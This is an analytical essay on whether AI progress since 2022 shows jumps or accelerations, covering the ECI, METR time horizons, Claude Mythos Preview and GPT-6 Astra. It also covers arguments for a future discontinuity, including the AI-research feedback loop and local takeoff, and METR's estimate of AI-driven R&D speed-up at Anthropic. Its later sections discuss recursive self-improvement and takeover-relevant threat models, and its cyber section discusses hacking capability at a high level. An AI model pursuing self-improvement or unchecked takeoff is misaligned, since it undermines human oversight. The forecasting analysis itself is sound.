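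The plain axis also gives some strange results. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At the 80% level, the update was about 40% as large as all earlier progress. METR has repeatedly warned against reading its horizons as a measure of usefulness in ordinary jobs. This weakens the economic argument for using minutes, which is that employers pay for labour by the hour and a model that can do twice as much work may be worth twice as much.

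Taking the logarithm doesn't completely solve the problem either. Nguyen and Fithian used data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted held-out results better than the usual one on all twelve of their measures, though the margins were sometimes small enough to be due to chance. A sudden rise from 4 minutes to 15 could thus reflect only a small improvement in capability.

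They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's published curve on its logarithmic axis. So that curve seems to be a decent summary of how well models do on these 228 tasks, even where the minutes are misleading. Longer tasks might introduce new flat or steep stretches, and nobody can tell in advance where.

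### In defence of the two measures

Much of what people want to know is unaffected by Lewis's criticism. An increasing transformation doesn't change the order of the models, so if GPT-5 is above GPT-4 on the ECI, it is also above it on e^ECI. Lewis accepts that very large differences can sometimes be ranked too. The gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, even though democracy has no unit of measurement. He also agrees that capability is closer to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the 250th power, but he doesn't think it is close enough to support claims about exact rates.

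The strongest argument for the ECI is that it has to fit dozens of benchmarks at once, so a quirk in one test has limited influence and a model that specialises in one kind of task won't score highly overall. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that benchmarks share many of the same biases, so twenty that agree may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, but they point out that many uses of the index don't require the score to have an intuitive meaning, such as estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability.

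The index sometimes clashes with people's impressions. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by Ho and colleagues' method, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. The researchers suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that there was too little data on older models. Lewis thinks the index's step sizes were never reliable. Neither side can probably settle this without an outside check on what a unit of the index means.

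Time horizons have units that people understand. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* treats them as one of the more natural measures for this reason, along with how much faster people work with AI. "It can do half of the software tasks that take an engineer two hours" means something by itself, whereas an ECI of 140 means something only in comparison with other scores. However, time horizons cover a much narrower range of tasks than the ECI does.

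Lewis prefers economic measures where possible, because revenue and unemployment have real units and people already care about them. One commenter liked revenue as a measure but noted that extrapolating it would make Anthropic's revenue equal to the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Dates and levels

Some claims about sudden progress don't need an interval scale. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best model will reach an ECI of 150 in February 2026, and GPT-5 reaches it in August 2025. The level arrived six months early, and replacing the index with its logarithm or exponential wouldn't change that. Nor would it change how long a rival takes to reach a level the leader had already reached.

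The forecast may still depend on the scale. If the four models above were spaced a year apart, a straight line through the first three capabilities would have predicted GPT-5's level about 13 months after o1, while a line through the minutes would have predicted it more than six years after. Either forecast could be compared with the actual date, but "ahead of trend" means little without specifying which trend.

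The level being forecast also has to stay fixed. Epoch AI recalculates the ECI as new results come in, so the same score can later mean a slightly different ability. It is safer to forecast when a model will first match GPT-5 on a named set of benchmarks, or solve half of a fixed set of problems under the same conditions.

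## Jumps and accelerations in the overall record since 2022

By most general measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before. This acceleration is the best-supported break in the recent record. There was probably also a jump when the first reasoning models appeared. The evidence for jumps in later releases is weaker. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra both beat some expectations in 2026, but by how much depends on whose past progress is used to set the expectation.

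### Testing for an acceleration

A flexible curve will usually fit past data better than a straight line, even if progress has been steady, so a better fit is weak evidence of an acceleration. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted the results of later models. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted results for the next six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first early group ended in June 2024.

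These were the eight curves, from slowest to fastest growth, where y is the metric and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Stays the same |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two straight lines | Can change once, with or without a jump |
| One line, or two that meet at a bend | One or two straight lines | Can change once, without a jump |
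| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI tried them on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The separate lines gave the best predictions on the first three, and they showed the jump and steeper slope for reasoning models described earlier.

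The smoothly accelerating curves that did almost as well closely match the two straight lines over the past but diverge from them in the future. Progress will continue at its present rate if the two straight lines are right, but will keep speeding up if the exponential is right. Epoch AI checked its ranking by leaving out one model or block of data at a time to see whether a different curve ranked first, but it calls this an approximate technique and not a formal test.

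More frequent model releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its tests on four versions of the data, including one that fills the gaps between record-setting models with sloping lines. The main conclusions stayed the same.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not recently focused on training models for these conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

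"Reasoning models" is also a loose label for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers trained models to reason at length, used more compute on each answer, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover those two fields. They now improve two or three times as fast as before, but progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check automatically.

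### How big was the jump in 2024?

In a later analysis with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The record for non-reasoning models had risen by 6 a year. Epoch AI's published trend lines make it possible to separate the jump from the acceleration:

| Date | Line for non-reasoning models | Line for reasoning models | Gap in points | Gap in years at the old rate |
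|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 September 2026 | 145.2 | 165.3 | 20.1 | 3.1 |

The jump, shown in the first row, was worth about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope accounts for the rest of the gap, which was almost two and a half years by September 2026. The acceleration has therefore contributed about three times as much to the gap as the jump, and its share grows every month.

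The last figure for non-reasoning models is an extrapolation. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so no later results show whether the earlier trend would have continued. Progress in non-reasoning models might also have sped up, or it might have slowed as easy improvements ran out.

The jump was not obvious at first. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, four points above the old trend line. That was still within Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record at that date, which was about 127 to 138 given the usual scatter. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, above the range's new upper limit of about 139 and some 16 months ahead of the old trend line. Luck was a reasonable explanation for the September result alone, but by December it had become hard to believe.

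### When did progress speed up?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15, an increase of nearly 90%. The analysis used 17 record-setting models from a dataset that began in December 2021 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the rate.

The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times for the size, and between March 2023 and August 2024 for the date. By one standard measure, the data favoured two lines over one by a factor of about six, which is moderate evidence. Epoch AI had not yet compared the two-line fit with a smooth exponential.

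April 2024 seems too early for reasoning models to have caused the acceleration, but the method may explain the date. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so its test could detect an acceleration but not a jump. If there was a jump, this requirement moves the bend earlier. For example, if the steep line for reasoning models in Epoch AI's later analysis is extended backwards, it crosses the other line around February 2024, seven months before any of those models existed. The April date is therefore compatible with a jump and an acceleration in September 2024.

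METR's time horizon has also grown faster recently. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated how long the 50% horizon takes to double, using data from three starting points:

| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

All three periods include the most recent models, so the contrast between the early and latest years must be larger than the table shows. Yet Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that growth in the time horizon had sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. The difference may partly come from the data, since GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes in the figures Epoch AI used and 214 minutes in METR's January table.

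In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

It is less clear whether progress has accelerated again since 2024. The best ECI score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 15.8 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is hardly a change. But if the comparison starts with o1 instead of o1-mini, the first rate drops to 11.5 and progress appears to have sped up by more than a third. One unusually good model at the start can produce this difference. The straight line through all the reasoning models is a better guide, and it still fits well. The time horizon can't resolve the question because the newest models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

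### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the model's system card, a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said its own progress had accelerated. It had built a private version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Anthropic measured the bend with a "slope ratio". It drew one line through its record-setting models up to a break date and another through those from that date on, then divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 would mean the slope had not changed. Anthropic put the break at each of the three models before Mythos in turn and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

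That is a wide range, and much of it probably comes from the length of the second period. Anthropic later reported, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that Mythos was 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year. Suppose an earlier model was exactly on that line. The slope from that model to Mythos would then depend on how long before Mythos it came out:

| Time between the two models | Expected gain | Gain with 5.8 extra points | Slope ratio |
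|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months | 5.1 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

Mythos is equally far above the line in every row. The ratio describes a lasting acceleration reasonably well, but it exaggerates a very recent one-off jump. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos, so if the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the second line is fitted to only two models.

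At 13.6 points a year, the 5.8 points represent about five months of progress. Adding the two months that had passed since Opus 4.6, Anthropic made roughly seven months of progress in two months, slightly more than the six months that Todd considered.

Even this figure is uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, so few could measure exactly how capable it was. Another reasonable choice of benchmarks could also have given its strengths more or less weight. To check whether every new model looks like a break when it is the latest one, Anthropic recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release. It concluded that progress had accelerated, but said that the size of the acceleration varied considerably with the data and method used.

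### Was Anthropic only catching up?

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with the company that the AI models available at the time had not helped them much. Anthropic withheld the details because they would reveal its research, although outside reviewers saw more. If the attribution is right, the bend isn't evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, but we also can't infer from it whether researchers will find something as useful next time.

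According to the AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted the Mythos result to the public ECI scale and concluded that Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. If he is right, Mythos would be a break in Anthropic's record but not in the industry's. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that this analysis was meaningful.

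Any such conversion is unreliable, because Anthropic's private index and the public one share few benchmarks and models. Anthropic warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. But the public scores support part of Naam's account. From o1-mini onwards, every model that set an overall record came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set one in June 2026. It scored 162.5, only half a point above Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models.

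Catching up probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below Epoch AI's industry trend line when it came out in February. The two indices rise at similar rates, so if their points are about the same size, a model that exactly caught up with that line would have been 2.2 points above Anthropic's trend instead of 5.8. The remaining 3.6 points equal about three months of progress, which is well within the scatter of past records.

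Thezvi accepted the comparison with other companies but thought Anthropic's own models were the better baseline. Claude models had always done relatively badly on the ECI, so if that changed, future ones should be expected to score higher too. He attributed the jump to Mythos being larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and thought it was roughly where one would expect given its size and the time that had passed. The break, in his view, was that Anthropic had learned to make good use of a larger model.

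Anthropic's own trend is the right baseline for judging whether something changed at Anthropic. Mythos looks like a modest surprise against the industry's trend, which is more relevant to whether the world got a given ability earlier than expected.

Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1 point above the old trend on Anthropic's index, within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that Mythos was a one-off, because nine days is far too short for Mythos to have helped build Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 was not meant to beat Mythos.

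Later Opus models are a better test. These are their scores on the public ECI:

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 |

The scores rose by 17 points a year between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and by 14 points a year between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, so there is no sign that Anthropic's Opus models began improving faster after Mythos. This makes a temporary gain more likely than the start of a much faster trend. A small acceleration is still possible, because there are only five scores and each is uncertain by two or three points.

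### Mythos and cybersecurity

Mythos stood out more at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The trend includes other companies' models, so catching up with them can't explain Mythos's lead.

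Tests on newer and harder benchmarks showed a difference between the final version of Mythos and GPT-5.5. Some people had concluded that the two models were about equally good, partly because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known vulnerability in a program into a working attack. Finding vulnerabilities is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in it is much weaker. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help companies search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities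 if anyone had spent as much on searching.

Mythos's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this interpretation. Curl's maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one more low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But curl is only one program, and an exceptionally well-checked one, so Mythos may have made more of a difference elsewhere.

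The writer Scott Alexander argued that the progress in hacking was mostly continuous. Thezvi quotes him noting that the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. His argument resembles Schaeffer and colleagues' point about emergent abilities, that a test with a threshold can make steady improvement look sudden.

Thezvi agreed, but replied that sometimes the tasks above the threshold are the ones that matter. For example, Mythos was the first model to complete every step of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. That is a real change for a criminal who needs to take over the whole network, even if the average number of completed steps has been rising smoothly.

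Epoch AI's index uses the average number of steps for this test, so its seven-month estimate doesn't depend on counting only complete attacks. That estimate is the strongest evidence that Mythos was well ahead of an industry-wide trend, but it covers only one field, and the lower end of its interval is three months.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 167, the highest score at the time. Whether this was ahead of trend depends on the starting point:

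| Starting point | Expected score on 3 September | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 165 two days earlier | 165.1 | 1.9 points, or about 50 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 162 on 23 April | 167.1 | None |
| Epoch AI's line through 13 record-setting models | 165.3 | 1.7 points, or about 44 days |

The first two rows are based on an assumed rise of 14 points a year. Their results differ because a comparison with one earlier model depends on whether that model was above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was about 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line when it came out, so a later model had to be equally far above the line to appear on trend in a comparison with it. The third row uses all the records up to June, which avoids this problem.

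A six-week lead is also too small for the index to measure reliably. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, roughly three points on either side, which is about two and a half months of progress. Part of this uncertainty affects all the models in the same way, so the gap between two of them may be more certain than either score, but a two-point gap could still easily disappear.

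In Epoch AI's earlier data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the September data, it was a quarter of a point behind. The order of the same two models changed because Epoch AI had recalculated the index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

Assuming the trend continued, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model released on 3 September was 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score of 167 set a new record but was well inside that range. The trend was already steep, and the release shows no clear sign of a jump above it.

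OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On Epoch AI's trend line, a record-setting model released on 12 November should score about 168. A score above 174 would be surprising, because it would be above the 90% range and about five months ahead of trend.

### Why the ten-year threshold doesn't carry over

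None of these releases comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. At 14 ECI points a year, a single release would have to gain 140 points. The entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra was about 41 points. The weakest model in Epoch AI's data, a small one from 2022, scores about 50, so even from that level a 140-point jump would end far above Astra's score.

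The threshold is even stranger for the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, ten years of progress is 41 doublings, or a factor of more than two trillion. To meet the threshold, the successor to a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to do tasks lasting about 250 million years.

AI Impacts chose its threshold for records that often stretched over decades or centuries, while the ECI data cover less than five years. A ten-year jump would therefore be more than twice as large as all the progress in the ECI data.

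A much smaller jump could still be very disruptive. Two years of progress at the present rate is 28 points, more than the gap between o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and Claude Fable 5, one of the best models of mid-2026. If one company gained 28 points in a single release, its rivals would be that far behind, but AI Impacts would not count the jump as even a moderate discontinuity.

A threshold in months would be more useful. One way to set it is by the normal scatter around the trend, which for the ECI means a lead of about five months. By that standard, o1 clearly broke from the trend for non-reasoning models, which it led by 16 months. Mythos was near the threshold on Anthropic's own index and probably past it in cybersecurity, while Astra was well short of it.

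## Arguments that a jump is still to come

AI had progressed without a large jump up to late 2026, but one could still come. There are several arguments that AGI is unlike other technologies and that a jump is likely near it. AI Impacts reviewed the main ones and found none convincing enough to raise the chance of a large discontinuity much above the very low rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open.

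Some of these arguments are predictions about the ability of the best system, and others only about how many systems there will be or how many jobs they can do. The most discussed argument, the feedback loop, implies an acceleration.

### Humans and other apes

Humans are vastly more successful than other apes at things like building cities and curing diseases. Yet they are closely related, and evolution had little time to change the human brain after their lineages split. So a small change near the human level seems to have produced an enormous gain, and a small change to an AI system near that level might do the same. If the change that mattered was brain size, developers might get this gain just by using more hardware. Ability would then jump between one system and a slightly larger one.

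The best reply is that evolution selected for animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, not for cities or medicine, and it is unclear whether early humans were much better at this than other apes. AI Impacts suggests that if evolution had selected for science and engineering, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were only somewhat worse at them than people are. AI developers are aiming at such skills directly, so their systems should pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

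It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence. Language lets people pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. If this accumulation was the decisive change, language models may already have had much of the benefit, since they learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries.

The hardware version of the argument has a further problem. If adding hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be adding as much as they could afford, leaving no cheap improvement to make at the last moment. A jump would require something else, such as a new algorithm, to make hardware suddenly more useful.

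### One missing algorithm

If general intelligence depends on one fairly simple method that nobody has found, discovering it would bring a huge gain at once, because people tend to discover simple things in one or two steps and this one would be extremely valuable. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions.

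In a more recent version, that reason is the brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure and learns most of what it does after birth. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into the genome, which is small. Brains that evolved on the African savannah also let people invent farming and rockets. So there is at least one learning method that can do this, and neuroscientists don't yet know what it is. If language models lack it and can't reach AGI without it, AGI will come from some other line of research that looks unimportant today.

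One proponent expects the resulting jump to be extreme. He guesses that a single graphics chip from a gaming computer could train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks getting from the first clearly important results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research and two years, even without AI improving itself. Indices based on language models would stay on trend until the new system arrived, so its arrival would be a jump. It could also be a local takeoff, because a small group could build the system.

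Critics object that someone would build an incomplete version first, which would already be useful, attract investors, and be improved step by step. Proponents answer that incomplete versions may be of little use. A language model gets a head start by imitating what people have written, but a system that learns everything for itself, as AlphaZero did, has no such head start. By the time it could do anything that language models couldn't, it might need only more training to surpass the best humans. Proponents also argue that a smooth takeoff would require an obstacle that takes years to remove, and they ask what that obstacle would be.

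Limited hardware is one possible reason a jump has not happened yet. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If an AI system needed one byte for each, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming chip has. The comparison is loose because a connection in the brain may not correspond to one stored number, and the hardware argument also depends on much else that nobody knows.

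The timing is uncertain too. Scientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding the missing method, so if language models stall, AGI could still be far away. But one 2025 estimate put the cost of a training run with about as many calculations as a brain performs in a lifetime at roughly $200,000, so many more people can now try ideas at that scale. The first premise is the easiest to check. If language models keep taking over harder work, a missing method will have less and less to add.

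### Copying a finished system

The number of capable AI systems could jump once the first AGI is trained, even if no individual system improves further, because software is easy to copy. Suppose a company spends three months training the first AGI on 100,000 chips, and one chip is enough to run one copy. On the day training ends, the company can run 100,000 copies on the chips it already has.

However, those chips would already have been running something. AI Impacts compares this with the release of a new audio player. Millions of people can install it at once, but it mostly replaces players that were slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but not cause one, because it produces a big change only if the new system is already far better than the one it replaces.

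This reply has become more persuasive now that companies run AI systems in large numbers. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A somewhat better model would replace those agents, and the number of artificial workers might hardly change.

### Uneven skills

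A system can take over a whole job only when it is good enough at every part of it. By then, as in Baumann's argument about human-level AI, it will be far better than people at some parts, and those superhuman skills will all come into use at once. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer.

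The effect would be larger if AI lacked the same skill for many jobs. Suppose AI can do everything 40 occupations require except remember what happened last month. A system that gained this kind of memory could suddenly do all 40 jobs, although only one of its skills had improved.

AI Impacts replies that people rarely have to replace a worker all at once. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years without letting them steer, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. An office can likewise give AI the parts of a job it does well and keep people for the rest, which spreads out the gain. This doesn't work for every skill, since a computer's fast reactions don't help a person who is steering. Also, one technology often replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare.

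A related argument is that gradual improvement can lead to a sudden jump in value. Boats can improve gradually, but they become much more useful once one can reach the next island. AGI might cross a similar threshold when it becomes slightly better than its human competitors.

AI Impacts answers with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make one. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. People also differ in skill, and AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times, so there may be no single threshold to cross.

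The reply about guns assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. The experiments on emergent abilities suggest that AI developers sometimes find out where it is only after a model has crossed it, in which case they can't have used up the gains in advance.

### Starting high

A new technology can start at a high value on some measures. The first aeroplane couldn't fly far, but it was about 40 feet wide, and its builders didn't have to work up to that width from a tiny one. AGI might also start high, on a measure that people care about, because it would be an especially new kind of technology. Progress on that measure would then go from nothing to a great deal in one step. The size of the jump in years of earlier progress would be undefined, as it was for the first Xootr scooter, because there would be no earlier progress to compare it with.

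But important measures usually have a history. If AGI had some new quality that could transform the economy, it should also cause a jump in older measures, such as how much profit a company can make from given resources. The only examples of starting high that AI Impacts could think of were on measures that don't matter much. People are also a counterexample to the idea that general intelligence has to start at a superhuman level, since they are general but presumably far from the best possible.

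### The feedback loop

Research makes AI better, and better AI can do more of the research or do it faster, so each improvement should make the next one come sooner. This argument mainly supports what Garfinkel calls an explosive aftermath, but this feedback loop could start well before AGI, because the systems only need to be good at AI research.

Feedback loops of this kind are common, as AI Impacts points out, and very few run fast enough or long enough to dominate anything. Whether this one would depends on two numbers. Call the amount by which research speeds up each time AI's ability doubles s, and the amount by which the research needed for the next doubling grows h. Then

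next doubling time = last doubling time × h ÷ s

If AI makes research twice as fast with each doubling (s = 2), and the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| Growth in research needed (h) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12 months | 9.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
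| 2.5 | 12 months | 15 months | 29 months | 89 months | 33 years |

In the first row, research speeds up by more than it gets harder, so progress accelerates. In the second, the two effects cancel and AI improves at a constant exponential rate. In the third, the loop still helps, but not enough to stop progress from slowing.

In calculus notation, the same result is dA/dt = cAᵠ⁺¹, where A is ability, c is a constant and q = log₂(s ÷ h). Growth is faster than exponential if q is above zero, exponential if q is zero, and slower than exponential if q is below zero. This adds diminishing returns to Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode. If s and h never change, steady exponential growth still requires them to be exactly equal, but they probably will change.

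The first row contains no jump. Someone who expected each doubling to take as long as the last would never be wrong by more than two and a half months, and a search for ten-year discontinuities would find none. Yet the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks, and AI's ability grows a thousandfold in four and a half years. Progress can therefore be continuous and still become too fast for anyone to react.

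The formula can't hold forever, because the first row implies an infinite number of doublings within five years. Before then, developers would run into limits on chips, data or what software can do, so h would rise or s would fall. The effect would depend on how many doublings happened before the loop faded, ranging from a modest speed-up after one or two to a vast change after ten.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

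The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth this argument depends on is implausible. Good ideas get harder to find, which raises h, and intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it, which lowers s. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits, and thinks that people who predict such extraordinary growth should provide strong evidence for it.

The history of computer chips is a useful test of the argument that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each one needed only around 15% more research than the last, which puts h at about 1.15. Progress would have accelerated if every doubling had made chip designers 20% faster, and slowed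 if it had made them only 10% faster. The argument therefore counts against acceleration only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the researchers improve.

Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, think the loop could pass this test through better software alone. If a new algorithm halves the computing power an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, which can bring s close to 2 once AI does all the research. They infer from past improvements in the efficiency of AI software that such gains could outpace the rising difficulty. They are extrapolating from a period when people did the research, and the returns might be lower when machines do it.

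Bottlenecks are harder to answer. Suppose AI makes a share p of the research m times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ m)

If 40% of the time goes on waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could make the whole process only 2.5 times as fast. Defenders of the loop reply that better researchers would choose more informative experiments, and more efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips. But if lessons from small models often don't carry over to large ones, the number of chips will limit progress however clever the researchers are.

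### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By 2026 there was direct evidence from inside Anthropic, whose test for a dramatic change is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold speed-up in its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

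thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. That estimate neither shows nor rules out that the company had passed its test.

In a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

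METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main conclusion, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports it, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several of the other estimates:

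| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The last row is more relevant to the industry as a whole than to one company. METR offers two explanations for its lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and then caught up, which would make 1.4 the more accurate figure. Alternatively, 1.4 may be too low because other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

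The public Opus models showed no lasting speed-up after Mythos, but METR's data also included models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi thinks these unreleased models rule out a single step at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, which one could still have argued for from the public models alone.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so that can't be the explanation. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Globaia reports that a group of forecasters converted these figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Presumably they applied the 80% to the logarithm, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74.

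On that reading, Anthropic was near its twofold test but had not passed it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the same evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

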